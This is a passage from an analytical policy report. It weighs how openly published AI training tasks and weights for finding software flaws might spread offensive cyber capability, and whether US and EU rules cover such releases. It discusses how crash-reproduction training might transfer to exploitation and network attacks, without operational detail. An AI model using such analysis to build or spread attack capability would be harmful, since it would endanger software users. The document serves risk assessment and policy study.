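| 20% | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 5.0 |

If everyone installs the fixes, better tools help the attacker at first but eventually favour the defender, who by then finds nearly every flaw. If only half the machines get the fixes, the attacker gains from every improvement. Delangue's optimism fits the middle column, and Papadatos's hospital fits the last. The numbers are invented, and the model treats the two searches as independent. If both sides use the same tool, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps a defender who searches first.

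Events in October 2026 are consistent with either view. Lambert's best guess is that more people and money have gone into patching software. The *Wall Street Journal* reported strain on incident responders, which seems to Lambert like "the system working". But Lambert expects the number of newly found flaws to keep rising for a long time, and every fix has to reach the machines that need it.

Crash reproduction seems to favour defenders. A maintainer who receives an input that triggers a flaw can use it to confirm the report, find the cause and test the repair. An attacker with the same input still needs an exploit. The defenders' advantage would shrink if training on crash reproduction also taught models to write exploits.

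### Narrow transfer, broad transfer or general training

How dangerous an open recipe is depends on what else the training teaches, and on whether models would learn the same skills without it.

| | Narrow transfer | Broad transfer | Skill from general training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What crash practice teaches | More crash reproduction, mainly of memory errors | Some exploitation, logic bugs and network attacks too | Little beyond what coding practice teaches |
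| What publishing the tasks adds to offence | Little, since a crash is not an attack | Potentially a lot, from tasks that look fairly harmless | Little, since coding tasks would do as well |
| What withholding the tasks achieves | Little, and defenders lose a useful tool | A delay, until someone rebuilds them | Almost nothing |
| What would limit the spread | Mainly care with exploit-training tasks | Care with all security-training tasks | Limits on the release of capable models in general |

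Reinforcement learning raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score on crashes by 15.7 points. Narrow transfer, at a ratio of 0.1, would raise its score on another offensive skill by 1.6 points, too little to matter much. Broad transfer, at a ratio of 0.5, would raise that score by about eight points, and every new batch of crash tasks would add to attackers' skill. No one has published a result showing either level of transfer.

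Broad transfer would also make it much harder to judge whether a set of training tasks is safe to release. A developer can recognise exploit-training tasks as dangerous, but a set of known, already patched crashes looks like a tool for software testing. If a model could learn to attack networks by training on those crashes, inspecting the tasks would not reveal the risk. The developer would have to train a model on them and test it on skills they don't require.

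If the skill comes from general training, the argument about recipes becomes much weaker, but the broader concern about the spread of offensive capability becomes stronger. Claude Opus 5 became good at exploitation although Anthropic avoided training it on cyber tasks. An open-weight developer could unintentionally produce a model with the same skill just by making it better at programming. Keeping security tasks private would then protect nobody, because every improvement in open models' coding ability would also make them better at attacking software.

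Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed models by about four months in general capability and six to seven months in cyber. If general ability completely determined security skill, the two gaps should be about the same, so the difference suggests that closed models have some further advantage in security. That advantage could come from security training, or from an ability to sustain long tasks that general benchmarks measure poorly. But the cyber figure is for one model and the general figure is an average over many, so the difference may mean little.

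The evidence in earlier sections suggests that general training accounts for most of a model's ability to find flaws, while specialised practice helps more with building exploits. If so, Xiaomi's most consequential release for offence was the weights of Pro, which can already build some exploits. The 1,000 crash tasks probably matter much less, unless transfer turns out to be broad. A public set of exploit-training tasks with reliable automatic checks would be more concerning than either the crash tasks or the small model.

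### What developers publish and withhold

Developers can withhold weights, training data, environments, details of their methods, or access to a model, but none of these measures fully prevents others from gaining the skill.

| What developers withhold | Example | Why the skill can still spread |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | OpenAI published gpt-oss but not the version it trained to attack | Others can train the published version |
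| Training data | Xiaomi seems to have kept the recordings behind its small model | The published models can produce similar recordings |
| Environments | Bugcrowd supplies its environments to particular companies | The underlying bugs are often public |
| Method details | Wallace and colleagues describe their training only in outline | Other groups have published comparable methods |
| Access | OpenAI offers GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved defenders | Open models catch up within months |

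Withholding weights is the most effective of these measures because it is the only way to control who uses a model. It also keeps the choice open, since a company can publish weights later but can't take them back. The other measures mainly slow people down, which can still be valuable if defenders use the delay to find and patch flaws first.

Wallace and colleagues defended publishing their outline by arguing that the value of openness about the risk outweighed the help it gave adversaries. Their experiment had barely improved the model's cyber skills, so the decision was easy. A team that found a cheap method with large gains would face a harder decision, because outside scrutiny would matter more but adversaries would also gain more from copying the method.

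Restricting access works less well if outsiders can train their own models on a closed model's answers. Graphistry suggested to Axios that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 may be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, meaning that Z.ai trained it on their outputs without permission. The allegation is unproven, and Z.ai didn't respond to Axios's request for comment. If it is true, some of GLM-5.2's security skill could have come from closed models, even though their developers had published neither the weights nor the training recipe.

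Developers could also try to publish models that resist harmful training. Wallace and colleagues list this as a research direction, along with making society more resilient to attacks. For security, this is difficult even in principle, because a model that can't learn to find flaws would also be worse at repairing them.

### Whether US and EU rules reach open recipes

The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models. The Next Web reports that the framework does not so far cover open models. Even if it did, no developer would have to take part, and a Chinese company such as Xiaomi would have less reason than most to do so.

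Governments test open models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) includes results on ExploitBench. Defenders can use such tests to learn what to expect, but the tests don't restrict what a developer may publish.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on the providers of general-purpose models, including foreign companies that offer them in the EU. It exempts open models from some paperwork, but not if they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Providers of any model that poses systemic risk have to test it, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models.

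A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token. MiMo-V2.6-Pro uses 42 billion parameters for each token and pretrained on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × 42 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴

That is about three-quarters of the threshold. Mid-training would raise the total, and about 10 trillion more tokens would take it past the threshold, but *MiMo-V2.6* doesn't give the number of mid-training tokens. Flash's total is about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. So the strictest EU duties may not apply automatically to either model, even though Pro can build complete exploits.

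A compute threshold is a poor guide to this kind of risk, because a developer could greatly change what a model can attack while barely changing its total training compute. Pro's reinforcement learning covered roughly 80 to 110 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the number used in pretraining, and security tasks were a small part of that reinforcement learning.

The Act's duties also apply to models and systems, not to separately published training tasks or software, so Xiaomi's 1,000 crash tasks and its training framework fall outside them. The small model counts as a model, but with 9 billion parameters it would need about 185 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, nearly four times as many as Flash had in pretraining.
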